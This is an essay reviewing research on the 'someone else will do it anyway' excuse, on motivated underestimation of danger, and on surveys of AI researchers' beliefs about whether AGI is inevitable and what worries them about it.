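Mayer and Smith reported in 2019 that people who thought climate change was unstoppable were less willing to change their behavior or pay towards limiting it. This finding is also a correlation. Gloom about the climate is common, especially among the young. When Caroline Hickman and her colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries in 2021, 56 percent agreed that humanity is doomed. But a person can think this and still go to protests, so the answer is a better measure of despair than of fatalism.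 How much the world warms also depends on how much more fossil fuel people burn, so someone can be right that it will get hotter and wrong that further emissions make no difference.

### One person among eight

A narrower belief than fatalism is that people could change the outcome, but that one person's refusal won't, because someone else will do what that person refuses to do. *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019) gives examples of this justification, the replacement excuse. In 2016 the British foreign secretary, Boris Johnson, defended arms sales to Saudi Arabia by saying that other Western countries would rapidly take Britain's place if it stopped selling. Andrew Fastow, who went to prison for his part in the fraud at the energy company Enron, said that if he had refused, the company would have "just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse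 it".

Falk and his co-authors tested the power of the thought that someone else will do it anyway by offering people money to let mice die. The 252 participants, mostly students in Bonn, watched a film of mice being gassed. Of these, 124 decided alone. Each could take €10 and let one healthy mouse die, or take nothing and let it live out its two years or so in a comfortable cage. The other 128 decided in groups of eight, each responsible for eight mice. Anyone who chose the money got €10, and if at least one person in the group chose it, all eight mice died. Nobody knew what the others had chosen.

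Of those deciding alone, 46.0 percent took the money, compared with 58.6 percent of those in groups (*p* = .04). The difference in deaths was much larger, because every group contained at least one person who took the money, so every mouse in the group condition died.

A person who cares about the mice might still take the money if she thinks someone else probably will. Suppose getting €10 is worth 1 to her, the deaths bother her by *c* on the same scale, and she puts the chance that the other seven all refuse at *b*. Taking the money gives her 1 − *c*. If she refuses, the mice still die unless everyone else refuses too, so on average she gets −(1 − *b*) × *c*. Taking the money is therefore at least as good whenever *b* × *c* is no more than 1. Someone who minds the deaths five times as much as she wants the money should refuse when she is alone, since *b* is then 1. In a group, she should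 take the money if she thinks the chance that all the others will refuse is below 20 percent.

The participants' answers fit this reasoning. Those who thought it less likely that all the others would refuse the money took it more often (a correlation of −.54). In an earlier version of the paper, Falk and Szech (2017) reported that 17 people guessed that nobody else in their group would take the money, and that only one of them took it. But 17.9 percent of those who were certain that their own choice couldn't save the mice refused the money anyway.

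Most participants overestimated the chance that the seven others would all refuse the money. If 58.6 percent of people take it, that chance is 0.414 to the seventh power, or about 0.2 percent, but around half of the participants put it above 10 percent. A better grasp of the odds would therefore have made them behave worse. Those who thought that the mice would die whatever they did were right, because enough other people were willing to take the money, some of them probably because they expected the same thing.

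Falk and colleagues estimated from the choices and guesses that the average participant would have needed about €71 to make up for the death of eight mice. If so, each group destroyed something its members valued far more than the money they received. The estimate assumes that how much people mind the deaths is unrelated to how decisive they think they are, which may not be true.

The participants learned only afterwards that the mice were surplus laboratory animals, which would have been gassed without the experiment. People who decided alone could have told themselves that their mouse would die anyway, but they would have been wrong, because they could have saved it.

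### Children's charity, in turn

A second experiment replaced the mice with a charity for children with cancer. People deciding alone chose between €10 for themselves and a €15 donation, and 39.7 percent kept the money. In groups of eight, where one selfish choice canceled a donation of €120, 58.3 percent kept the money and no group donated. After the groups learned their results, the participants unexpectedly had to choose again. The share keeping the money rose by 12.5 percentage points in the groups and by less than one point among people deciding alone.

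Another 240 people decided one after another, knowing what those before them had done. In the first round, those who went first took the money about as often as people deciding alone (43.3 percent). In the second round, when most had seen their group's donation canceled, 76.7 percent of them took it. Once someone had canceled the donation, nearly everyone after that took the money, which is unsurprising because refusing it could no longer help anyone. Those who went first could still hope to save the donation, but a single bad result led many of them to give up.

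Feeling replaceable may not be the only reason people act more selfishly in a group. Falk and colleagues point out that people may also dislike being the only one in their group to go home without the money, or may feel betrayed by the others. Either feeling would make them more selfish even if they never considered whether their own choice was decisive. Replacing the other group members with a computer that overrode people's choices at random, with the same odds, would help to separate these motives, because people would have no other members to resent.

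### When everyone agrees that it is wrong

In the working paper *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017), Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir reported that people did not use the excuse that someone else would do it anyway when a social norm marked the selfish choice as immoral. Where no such norm existed, people were more inclined to be selfish if somebody else could otherwise take the same opportunity. In the published version (2023), Bartling and Özdemir claim only that the data are "consistent with the possibility" that a clear norm limits the excuse.

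Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* (2024), found a norm that did not stop people from acting against it. Participants bought and sold in a laboratory market where each trade canceled a donation for measles vaccines. In two versions of the market, each trader could trade at most one unit or at most three, so a trader who held back reduced the total number of trades. In a third, any trader could supply or buy everything, so holding back achieved nothing. There, 83 percent of participants tried to make trades that earned them almost nothing and did comparatively great harm, compared with 16 and 32 percent in the other two.

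Ziegler and colleagues also asked people how socially appropriate such trading was, and the answers were much the same after all three markets. On average, people still disapproved of it, although most of them took part.

The researchers got the same result when they put together people with similar, middling moral preferences. They checked this because one person can trade without limit in the third market, so a few ruthless traders could have done most of the damage. They also gave some traders selected information about earlier sessions to make them think that more of the others were trading, and those traders then traded more. This is better evidence than the correlation in the mouse experiment, because the researchers changed the belief themselves.

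The norm may have worked in one case and failed in the other because people in a market lasting many rounds see others breaking it, while people making a single choice can assume that others will respect it. The children's charity results fit this explanation, since people became more selfish after learning how their group had behaved. But the experiments differ in too many other ways for this to be more than a guess.

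### A seat on the plane

Danzer and Holzmann (2025), in *Excuse My Behavior*, tested the excuse on 2,414 people representative of the German population. Participants chose between a cheap flight from Munich to Paris and a more expensive train ride, between apples from New Zealand and from Germany, and between an ordinary and an organic cotton T-shirt. The choices were hypothetical, but a random fifth of the participants had one of theirs turned into a real outcome. For the travel choice, someone who had picked the flight received the €25 saved, while someone who had picked the train triggered a donation that would cut carbon dioxide emissions by 156 kilograms.

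People who read that the flight would take place anyway, and that someone else might take it if they didn't, chose the flight 5.5 percentage points more often than people who read nothing. The effect was similar but less certain for the T-shirt, and not significant for the apples. A different excuse, that the seat might otherwise stay empty, raised the share choosing the flight by 12.1 points.

These results are preliminary, and the randomly assigned groups were not quite balanced. The group that read the replacement excuse included fewer people with advanced school qualifications and more supporters of the AfD, a party that opposes climate policies. Danzer and Holzmann adjusted for this, but an effect of 5.5 points is small enough for such differences to matter.

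As they point out, the excuse also leaves out long-run effects. Suppose an airline adds a flight for every 150 extra passengers. A single ticket then has only a 1 in 150 chance of adding a flight, but if it does, it adds the emissions of the whole plane. On average, the passenger is still responsible for about one seat's worth of emissions. In the mouse experiment, the same calculation would not have made a participant responsible for much harm, because the chance of making a difference really was tiny and only eight mice were at stake.

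So the prediction behind the excuse is sometimes correct, but its accuracy depends on how much of the harm others would take over. If rival countries would replace 90 percent of the arms that Britain stopped selling, stopping would still prevent a tenth of the sales. Johnson also said that the rivals would sell with fewer scruples, and if so, withdrawing could make things worse. Falk and colleagues think that such claims may often be mere excuses.

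### Less responsible, but no less worried

In the formula for the mouse experiment, being in a group lowers *b*, the chance of making a difference, but does not change *c*. A person can therefore mind the deaths as much as before and still take the money. The participants had all seen the film, and being in a group of eight gave them no reason to think gassing a mouse was any gentler. Similarly, an engineer at an AI company could think the technology very dangerous and keep building it because a competitor would otherwise do so.

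The replacement excuse therefore works differently from the sweet lemon effect. The Stanford students who read that a large tuition increase was likely came to see the increase itself as less bad, while the traders who canceled vaccine donations still disapproved of what they did.

That is the simplest reading, but no one has tested it properly. Falk and his co-authors used people's choices to infer how much they minded the deaths, and didn't ask how responsible they felt. Danzer and Holzmann tried to measure the moral cost of each product by finding how much cheaper the flight had to be before people gave up the train. After reading the replacement excuse, people switched at a price gap about €2.70 smaller, a borderline result. But a person might switch sooner because she feels less responsible for the emissions or because she has decided that they do less harm, and the price gap doesn't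 show which. Researchers could ask participants how harmful the act is and how far it would be their own doing, while varying whether someone else would do it anyway.

### Deciding that there was never a chance

All of this assumes that people first come to believe that an outcome is inevitable and then change their opinions or behavior. But people can also come to believe that an outcome is inevitable because the belief suits them. The forum post *Overly convenient clusters* applies this idea to Aesop's fox. After deciding that he didn't want the grapes, the fox is tempted to conclude that he could never have reached them, although he might have managed with a ladder. In another of the post's examples, a man has downloaded so much pirated material that he believes it is too late for stopping to help him. That belief saves him the trouble of stopping, but it is false if most prosecutions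 follow recent offenses.

The psychologist Orit Tykocinski called this reaction to disappointment retroactive pessimism in a 2001 paper whose title begins "I never had a chance". She found that when people learned that someone had missed out on something good, they judged that the chances of getting it had been poor all along, and they did so more when the disappointment was greater.

Once people know how something turned out, they tend to think it was always likely to turn out that way, whether or not they care about it. This tendency, called hindsight bias, is a simpler explanation than a wish to feel better for why a loss looks inevitable. The size of the disappointment matters because only the wish to feel better obviously explains why a big loss should look more inevitable than a small one.

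A person who has just been turned down for a job can make the loss hurt less by deciding that the job was dull, which is sour grapes. She can also still think highly of the job but raise her estimate of how likely the rejection was, for example by deciding that the company was always going to hire the boss's nephew. In the tuition and election studies, the researchers supplied the odds, but outside the laboratory people have to estimate them for themselves. Someone who has stopped resisting an outcome, or has helped bring it about, has a motive to judge it likely.

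Retroactive pessimism applies to past events, where believing that nothing could have helped does little harm, except perhaps that people miss a lesson for next time. The same belief about the future is more harmful because it can stop them from doing something that would have worked. They may therefore be more careful about adopting it, or they may be less careful because no result has yet proved them wrong. Tykocinski's finding is consistent with both possibilities.

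The replacement experiments offer some evidence on whether people distort their estimates to excuse themselves. In the mouse experiment, participants made their own choice and immediately afterward guessed what the others would do, so those who had taken the money may have exaggerated how many others would. Falk and colleagues tested for this in the charity version by asking 87 people with nothing at stake to estimate the same odds. On average, these onlookers were no more likely than the participants to think that one person's choice could matter, and if anything, the participants thought their own choices mattered slightly more. That counts against a general self-serving bias, though the people who kept the money could still have been biased without it showing in the average.

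The German study suggests the opposite. When people read that the plane seat might stay empty, their estimate of how many participants would choose the flight was 6 points higher than that of people who had read nothing, even though what they read was, if anything, a reason to expect fewer. Danzer and Holzmann propose that people may have raised their estimates to make their own choice more acceptable. But this group had also chosen the flight more often, and people commonly assume that others are like themselves, so they may have guessed higher without wanting to excuse themselves.

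This possibility complicates every survey in which people who think something is inevitable also worry less or do less about it. Smokers may talk themselves into fatalism about cancer, and frequent flyers may do the same about the climate. Researchers could reduce the problem by asking for people's beliefs before they have anything to excuse, or by changing the beliefs experimentally, as Ziegler and colleagues did with their traders.

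A person's attitude to rules is another clue to whether this excuse is sincere. If she regrets the harm and goes along with it only because others would cause it anyway, she should welcome a law that binds everyone, since it would stop the others too. Holzmann (2026), in *Consumption Choices and Policy Preferences under Social Interdependence*, had people make purchases that caused carbon dioxide emissions, either as the only buyer in a small market or alongside a second buyer who could replace them. They then voted on whether to put a price on the emissions. Sharing the market lowered support by five percentage points when the revenue would go to the general state budget, and made no clear difference under the two other uses of the revenue. Holzmann attributes the higher total emissions in shared markets to buyers actually replacing one another, not to their beliefs about being replaced.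 Some voters may have disliked the tax for its cost or distrusted the government with the proceeds, so their votes don't prove that anyone's excuse was insincere.

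## From liking an outcome to underrating its danger

The tuition and traffic experiments measured how people felt about a change, not how much harm they expected from it. A motorcyclist can love her motorcycle and still think it dangerous, so showing that people come to like what they can't avoid doesn't show that they think it safe. The argument about people who build AI concerns their worry about risks, so it also depends on whether liking an outcome leads people to underrate its danger.

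Believing that something is unavoidable might make it look safer in two ways. People might come to like it and therefore judge it less dangerous. Or they might play down the danger because it frightens them, without liking the thing any better. The evidence on liking comes mainly from experiments about technologies, and the evidence on fear from people who live or work with a hazard.

### Judging risk by feeling

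Dangerous things that remain in use ought to be fairly useful on average, because people tend to ban or abandon whatever is both dangerous and useless. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) make this point in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, but note that the more beneficial people think something is, the less risky they usually think it is. People rate vaccines, antibiotics and X-rays high in benefit and low in risk, and smoking, alcohol and food additives the other way round.

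Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic linked this pattern to people's feelings in 1994. People who liked an activity or technology tended to judge its risks low and its benefits high, while people who disliked it did the opposite. Finucane and her co-authors, who included both men, called this way of judging the affect heuristic, "affect" being psychologists' word for feeling. For nuclear power, it would work like this:

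1. A woman has seen news reports and films about nuclear power, and the images she remembers carry good or bad feelings.
2. Someone asks her how risky it is. A careful answer would require accident rates, facts about waste and a good deal of thought.
3. She consults her overall feeling about nuclear power instead, which comes to mind at once. If the feeling is bad, she answers that the risk is high.
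4. When someone asks her about the benefits, she consults the same feeling and answers that they are low.

If people judge both the usefulness and the safety of nuclear power by one feeling about it, anything that improves that feeling should make nuclear power seem more useful and safer, even something unrelated to safety.

Alhakami and Slovic's result could also have arisen because people answered a slightly different question, about the balance of risk and benefit. Someone asked about the risk of X-rays, for example, might think carefully and answer "not very risky, considering what they do for you". Finucane and her co-authors tried to rule this out by giving people less time to weigh risk against benefit. They asked 54 psychology students in Western Australia to rate the risk and the benefit of 23 items, from bicycles to explosives. About half the students had 5.2 seconds for each rating,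 with a clock running down on the screen.

As predicted, the link was stronger among the hurried students. For each item, the researchers correlated students' risk ratings with their benefit ratings. The average correlation was −.37 with the time limit and −.12 without it. For alcoholic drinks, the figures were −.71 and .07. But when the researchers correlated each student's ratings across the items, the gap was smaller (−.45 against −.33) and fell just short of statistical significance, even on a lenient one-sided test. The time pressure was also mild, since the unhurried students took only about a second longer per rating. And a student in a hurry may rely on a settled opinion, such as being against pesticides, rather than on a feeling.

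### Reading only about risks, or only about benefits

The second experiment tested whether changing people's judgment of a technology's risks would change their judgment of its benefits, and vice versa. 219 students at the University of Oregon (the article also gives the number as 213, but the groups add up to 219) rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives to American society on 10-point scales. They then read a short text about each technology and rated it again. One group read only that the risks were high, one that the risks were low, one that the benefits were high, and one that the benefits were low.

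Students in the low-risk group learned, for example, that every nuclear plant has federal regulators on site and that the accident at Three Mile Island harmed nobody's health. Their average rating of nuclear power's risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61. Although they read nothing about benefits, their average rating of its benefits rose from 5.25 to 6.02.

Individual responses varied a lot around these averages. The texts shifted the intended judgment in the intended direction in only half of the 657 cases (219 students rating three technologies). In those cases, the other judgment changed as the affect heuristic predicts 45 percent of the time, did not change 31 percent of the time and changed in the opposite direction 23 percent of the time. Some of these changes must be random, because people's answers vary when they rate the same thing twice. If random changes go up as often as down, they could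 account for about half of the cases that fit the prediction.

Some students may also have had a sensible reason to lower their estimates of the risk. The high-benefit text described nuclear power as already producing a substantial proportion of American electricity, and a reader could infer that something so widely used can't be causing many disasters.

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022) repeated this experiment in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. They used the original texts and registered their plans in advance. The table shows how much people changed their rating of the quality they had not read about.

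| What people read | What they had read nothing about | Average change, 10-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| The risk is high | Benefit | −1.01 |
| The risk is low | Benefit | +0.74 |
| The benefit is high | Risk | −0.62 |
| The benefit is low | Risk | −0.14 |

The first three changes agree with the original study. The fourth does not fit the affect heuristic, because people who read that the benefits were low believed it but did not then judge the technologies riskier. The original results for nuclear power and food preservatives had the same weakness. Efendic and colleagues suggest that news about risks may stir people's feelings more than news about benefits does, and that people may know that useless technologies are seldom very dangerous.

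The replication makes it fairly certain that information about benefits can lower judgments of risk. Efendic and colleagues stress that it doesn't show that feelings are responsible. They also suggest that people may take "risky" and "beneficial" to mean little more than "bad" and "good". If so, someone could lower her risk rating without expecting fewer accidents. Asking people how many deaths a year they expect would help, since it is harder to express general approval with a number.

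The third row of the table matters most for people who make the best of an unavoidable outcome, because they find more good in it. In that row, the rating of risk fell by 0.62 points after people read a text written to persuade them of the benefits. People who only hear that an outcome is likely have to think of its benefits themselves, so any effect on their sense of danger is probably smaller. The fourth row suggests that sour grapes may have no such effect, so people who talk themselves out of wanting something may not start to think it dangerous.

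This argument still combines results from two sets of experiments on different people. Researchers could test the whole sequence at once by telling some residents that a new chemical plant near their town is unlikely and others that it is nearly certain, then asking them all how welcome it would be and how many accidents they expect.

### Students in unsafe buildings

The winter before he moved to the University of California, Los Angeles, the psychologist Darrin Lehman learned of a report on earthquake risk at the campus. Seismologists put the chance of a major earthquake in the Los Angeles Basin within 20 years at 90 percent. The report also rated the building where he would have his office "very poor". When Lehman asked his new colleagues about it, one said he wasn't worried because he worked on the top floor and would end up on top if the building fell down. Another wasn't worried because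 he worked in the basement, which he considered the safest place.

Lehman and Shelley Taylor later surveyed students and published the work in 1987. The Los Angeles Times' *How Are We Going to Cope With the Big One?* (1986) describes the results as Lehman presented them at a conference the year before. After a pilot study, Lehman and Taylor questioned 60 students living in high-rise dormitories rated "very poor" and 60 in three-story wooden buildings rated "good".

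Most students in both kinds of building said they were "a little" worried. On average, the students put the chance of a major earthquake at 63 percent, and 82 percent gave a figure below the experts' estimate of 90 percent. None had taken the usual precautions, such as collecting a flashlight, a radio and some water. Lehman and Taylor concluded that people facing such a threat ignore it or deny that it is serious, and do so more when the threat is greater.

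The claim that a greater threat produces more denial depends on a difference between students in safe and unsafe buildings. Students' low estimates of the chance of an earthquake don't establish the claim, because the same earthquake would shake both kinds of building. Those estimates show that students doubted the seismologists or had not heard the figure. The comparison between the two groups has several problems.

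The students were not randomly assigned to their buildings, so those in the high-rises may have been younger, newer to California or less anxious to begin with, and an anxious student may have deliberately picked a low wooden building. With 60 students in each group, a difference had to reach about 0.36 standard deviations to be statistically significant, so the study could also have missed a modest effect. Although 84 percent of the students had heard of the report, only 5 percent had read it. Many of those in the high-rises may have had nothing to deny because they didn't know how badly their building had scored.

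Students in the worse buildings had more reason to worry, yet the usual answer in both the better and worse buildings was "a little". Either denial or ignorance would explain this.

Jared Diamond claims in *Collapse* that pollsters find people more afraid that a high dam will burst the closer they live to it, up to a few miles below the dam. Closer than that, the fear declines, and people living right under the dam profess no concern at all. Diamond attributes this to denial, arguing that nobody could stay sane while looking up at the dam every day and expecting it to burst. Kaufman quotes the passage in *Psychological Denial and Dams* and asks whether the most worried people might have moved away.

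### Going back to work in a pandemic

*Motivated Optimism and Workplace Risk* (Orhun, Cohn and Raymond, 2024) comes closer to the question, because the researchers asked workers how large they thought a danger was that they could not avoid. It used a survey from May 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, of Americans who were on furlough or working from home and had no choice but to return to their workplaces. The researchers surveyed more than 3,800 people, according to the University of Michigan School of Information.

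Workers due back soon gave lower estimates of the risk of infection at work than workers due back later. They also gave higher estimates of the risk at home, which would make leaving home seem less of a sacrifice. Cohn reports that the differences were larger among people more likely to become severely ill if infected. The researchers explain these results as a way of managing anxiety.

The required return dates make this better evidence than the dams, because frightened workers could not choose a later date. But those due back soon may also have known more about safety at work, since employers who are about to reopen tell people about masks, cleaning and the space between desks. The first workplaces to reopen may also have been the safer ones. Knowing more about workplace safety doesn't explain why home looked more dangerous, though people in a town that was reopening could reasonably expect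 their families to bring the virus back. The larger differences among vulnerable people fit the anxiety explanation well, since they had the most to fear, but they also had the most reason to study the safety plan, which could also explain those differences.

All the workers had to return, whether in a week or in several months. The study therefore concerns how soon an unavoidable danger arrives. Showing the effect of having no choice would require a comparison with people who could choose to stay at home. Still, the results fit Laurin's finding that people come to terms with a change more as it becomes real. They also suggest that people may play down a danger without coming to like the outcome more, since nothing in the results implies that these workers had grown fonder of their offices.

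### A model of hazardous work

The economists George Akerlof and William Dickens proposed in 1982 that workers might talk themselves out of a fear and then neglect a precaution because of it. Unlike the people returning to work in the pandemic, the workers in their model choose the danger themselves, so cognitive dissonance can arise. A worker who thinks of herself as sensible has taken a job that a sensible person might refuse. The model runs as follows:

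1. Workers know how dangerous a job is, and some accept it because it pays more.
2. Fear is unpleasant, so once in the job they come to believe that it is safer than it is.
3. The belief persists.
4. Safety equipment that is well worth its price becomes available, and the workers decline it because they no longer believe they need it.

A hypothetical example shows how underrating a danger could benefit someone. Suppose a worker has a 10 percent chance each year of an accident that would cost her $1,000. If she believes the true figure, her fear in the first year is as bad for her as losing $200. If she believes the chance is smaller, her fear shrinks in proportion. In the second year, she can buy equipment for $40 that prevents the accident and so ends the fear. She will buy it only if she believes the chance of an accident is at least 4 percent, because 4 percent of $1,000 is $40.

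| Chance of an accident she believes in | Fear, first year | Equipment, second year | Expected accident cost, second year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent (true) | $200 | $40 | $0 | $240 |
| 4 percent | $80 | $40 | $0 | $120 |
| 0 percent | $0 | $0 | $100 | $100 |
| 0 percent, equipment compulsory | $0 | $40 | $0 | $40 |

The table leaves out the expected accident cost in the first year, which is $100 whatever she believes. If nobody forces her to use the equipment, she does best by believing that the job is perfectly safe. She then turns down equipment that costs $40 and would save her $100. A law that makes the equipment compulsory leaves her even better off, because she can keep her comfortable belief and still be protected. FEE's *Managing Dissonance in the Iron Triangle* (1996), an article from a free-market organization, observes that economists have used dissonance theory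 to justify various public policies.

Complete denial is not always the worker's best choice. If fear cost $100 in the first year instead of $200, the first three totals would be $140, $80 and $100. She would then do best to believe the chance was 4 percent, worrying less than she should but still buying the equipment. In this example, she denies the danger altogether only if the fear she avoids by doing so would cost her more than the equipment would save her.

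The economist Bryan Caplan, in *The Contributions of William T. Dickens*, describes the people in the model as fully rational agents who deliberately choose to be irrational. Taken literally, this is hard to imagine, because a worker who knows she has adopted a belief for comfort will not get much comfort from it. More realistically, she would skip the safety bulletin and spend her breaks with cheerful colleagues without fully realizing why.

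The model shows only that denying the danger could do a worker more good than harm. Researchers have to ask workers to find out whether they actually deny it.

### How workers in dangerous jobs see the danger

Econlib's *Job Safety* describes a survey of 496 workers in which 24 percent of those in the safest industries, such as women's outerwear manufacturing, considered their jobs dangerous. The more injuries an industry had, the larger this share was, which is the opposite of what we would expect if most workers believed what suited them. Exposure to a hazard can make people more worried. Lehman himself said he was "freaking out" within three days of starting work in his unsafe building.

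This is good evidence against complete denial, but it can't rule out partial denial. A logger who faces a 10 percent chance of injury and believes it is 5 percent will still answer that his job is dangerous.

In *Risk Perception, Dread, and the Value of Statistical Life* (2024), Singleton compared workers' reports of being exposed to death on the job with the actual risk. Among workers without a high school diploma, the two were almost unrelated, as one would expect if those in the most dangerous occupations underestimate the danger. More educated workers judged at least some kinds of risk more accurately. The less educated may have had less information. They probably also had fewer other jobs to go to, and so more need to feel safe in the one they had. A correlation can't distinguish between these explanations.

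A worker may underestimate a job's danger even if she never changes her mind about it. In a University of Chicago dissertation, Chikitani points out that when people are unsure of a job's dangers, those who take it tend to have been optimistic about them from the start. Suppose the true chance of a serious accident is 5 percent, and people's guesses range from 1 to 9 percent. If only those who guess 4 percent or less accept the job, they all underestimate the danger on the first day, before they have anything to rationalize.

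According to *Adaptive Responses to Chemical Labeling*, workers in high-risk jobs behave as if they learn about the dangers as they work, and quit if the risks prove too great for the wage. This counts against Akerlof and Dickens's model, in which workers understand the danger when they start and later come to underrate it.

The workers who stay may become less worried through familiarity, even if they have no desire to believe the job is safe. If the yearly chance of a serious accident is 5 percent, about 60 percent of workers will get through ten years without one (0.95 to the tenth power). Their record is weak evidence that the job is safe, since most workers would have the same record at that level of risk, but people tend to trust their own experience over a table of accident rates.

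Some of them will also have learned real facts about the danger. An operator at a chemical plant knows which valves have backups and how often the alarms work, and this knowledge may make her less afraid than her neighbors. For a hazard with a long history, researchers can check her estimate of the risk against accident records, as Singleton did for whole occupations. A new technology's worst accidents have not happened, so there are no such records, and it is much harder to tell whether the people closest to it are calm because they know more or because they would rather not worry.

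## What surveys show about expecting, wanting and fearing AI

In June and July 2024, a team at University College London asked AI researchers whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable, how fast AI should develop, and what worried them most about AI. AGI usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks, though definitions vary. We can therefore compare how much researchers who think AGI is inevitable want and fear it with how much other researchers do.

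### A survey of AI researchers

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyzes survey answers from 4,260 people, about 77 percent of whom worked in universities or research organizations. Of the 4,260, 51 percent agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24 percent disagreed, and the rest chose neither. The team had invited 99,516 people, of whom 7,595 (7.6 percent) started the survey. Their first report, UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), lists "a sense of technological inevitability" among its findings.

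Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) reports that 29 percent of the researchers surveyed thought AI should be developed as quickly as possible, while about 40 percent thought it shouldn't. Those who considered AGI inevitable were much more likely to favor developing AI as quickly as possible, and also more likely to think that AI has more benefits than risks. O'Donovan and colleagues call the difference in support for rapid development statistically significant. That alone doesn't show that the difference is large, because in a sample this size a gap of about 3.5 percentage points would be statistically significant.

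The researchers also answered an open question about what worried them most. Ananya Karanam, a member of the team, sorted 3,718 answers by hand. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam reports that the most common worries were malicious use (10.6 percent), misuse (9.9 percent) and misinformation (8.8 percent). Only 3.4 percent named existential risk, such as human extinction, and 4.0 percent named alignment and control, the problem of keeping AI in line with human values and under human control.

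Existential risk and alignment were the main worry of 5 percent of those who thought AGI inevitable and 1 percent of those who did not. Hype was the main worry of 2 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second. The paper doesn't make clear whether the 5 and 1 percent apply to existential risk and alignment separately or combined. They probably apply separately, because otherwise, if few people named both, about 18 percent of the undecided researchers would have had to name one or the other to produce the overall totals. If they do apply separately, roughly 95 researchers who thought AGI inevitable and 9 who did not named existential risk. The gap between the two percentages is about five times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

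### Wanting AI sooner and fearing it more

The survey only partly supports the claim that belief in inevitability dulls concern about AI. Respondents who thought AGI inevitable tended to view it more favorably and see less need to go slowly, but they also tended to worry more about a catastrophe. These correlations don't show that the belief caused the attitudes.

However, a person who thinks AGI will never arrive has no reason to worry about what it might do. The 24 percent who disagreed probably included many such people, as well as others who thought AGI was possible but that governments or companies could prevent it. Only the second group can fairly be compared with those who agreed, and the survey question does not separate the two.

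For example, suppose a skeptic thinks AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving and, if it arrives, a 40 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. She puts the overall risk at 4 percent. A believer thinks AGI has a 95 percent chance of arriving and, if it arrives, a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, so she puts the overall risk at 19 percent. The believer is more likely to name extinction in a survey, although she considers AGI itself only half as dangerous. She may even have persuaded herself to lower her estimate from 40 percent to 20 because she thinks AGI is coming. To find out whether she had, the team would have had to ask how dangerous AGI would be if someone built it.

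The question also asked people to name their greatest worry and didn't measure how worried they were. A researcher who thinks AI could well kill everyone may still write "misinformation" because she sees it every day. The results therefore count against the idea that believers in inevitability ignore catastrophic risk, but they can't show whether those believers underrate it.

### A shared cause

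Even the link between seeing AGI as inevitable and wanting it developed quickly may not come from rationalization. Some researchers are more impressed than others by what AI can do, which could lead them to expect AGI and, separately, to want its benefits soon.

The table uses invented numbers for 1,000 researchers to show how this could happen. Half are technical optimists, of whom 80 percent think AGI is inevitable and 50 percent want AI as quickly as possible. The other half are skeptics, of whom 20 percent think AGI is inevitable and 10 percent want AI as quickly as possible. Within each half, the share who want AI as quickly as possible is the same whether or not they think AGI is inevitable.

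| Invented group | Think AGI inevitable | Of these, want speed | Do not think so | Of these, want speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 optimists | 400 | 200 | 100 | 50 |
| 500 skeptics | 100 | 10 | 400 | 40 |
| All 1,000 | 500 | 210 (42 percent) | 500 | 90 (18 percent) |

In the bottom row, believers in inevitability are more than twice as likely as disbelievers to want speed, but this doesn't show that the belief made them keener. Most of the believers are optimists and most of the disbelievers are skeptics, and the difference disappears when believers and disbelievers are compared within each group.

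Technical optimism would also explain the answers about worries fairly well. People who expect AI to become very powerful have reason to expect large benefits and to fear losing control of it, while people who think it is overrated will worry about hype. Rationalization or wishful thinking could explain why those who expect powerful AI want faster development, but rationalization does not explain why more of them name extinction as a worry.

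### What the researchers had in mind

O'Donovan and colleagues deliberately left AGI undefined. One researcher may have pictured a competent office assistant and another a machine that outthinks all of humanity, which could lead them to disagree about how quickly to build it. Respondents also had to decide for themselves what "inevitable" meant. The statement mentioned no date, so a researcher who expected AGI in two hundred years could agree with it, as could one who thought governments could stop AGI but never would. Neither would necessarily believe that AGI will arrive whatever anyone does.

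Many researchers who thought AGI inevitable still held its makers responsible. Two thirds of the whole sample agreed that people who create AI systems should answer for the systems' effects in the world, and 51 percent thought AGI inevitable. At least 18 percent of the sample must therefore have held both views, which is about a third of those who thought AGI inevitable. The true overlap is probably larger. But it is easier for professors to hold "the people who create AI systems" responsible if they don't count themselves among those people.

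Few of the respondents build the most advanced systems. O'Donovan and colleagues warn that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to answer, and that AI research is moving into companies, where researchers' views may be harder to hear. Respondents who worked at companies were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. That could reflect better knowledge, a wish to feel comfortable about their work, or the kind of person who joins a company.

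In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, about the prospect of AI automating AI research (*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, 2026). The interviews can show how these researchers reason, but 25 are too few to establish whether those who think AGI is inevitable worry less than their colleagues.

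The London survey is also dated. Tech Brew notes that the team finished it before reasoning models arrived, which work through a problem at length before answering. AI has improved so much since 2024 that some of the researchers who doubted AGI then have probably changed their minds.

Some of the paper's statistics look wrong too. O'Donovan and colleagues report the same *p* value, .00002, for three different comparisons. One compares the shares of believers and disbelievers in AGI's inevitability who worried most about privacy (5 percent against 2 percent). The others compare researchers in firms and universities on hype (7 percent against 4 percent) and on the environment (0 against 2 percent). Gaps of different sizes between different groups would hardly ever produce the same *p* value, so at least two of the three are probably mistakes, unless the team used .00002 as a cutoff for all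 of them. None of the three comparisons involves speed or existential risk.

### Americans use AI more and like it no better

The public is more like the students in the tuition study than AI researchers are, because most people have no part in creating what they are judging. If people come to like what they expect, Americans should have grown more favorable toward AI as it spread.

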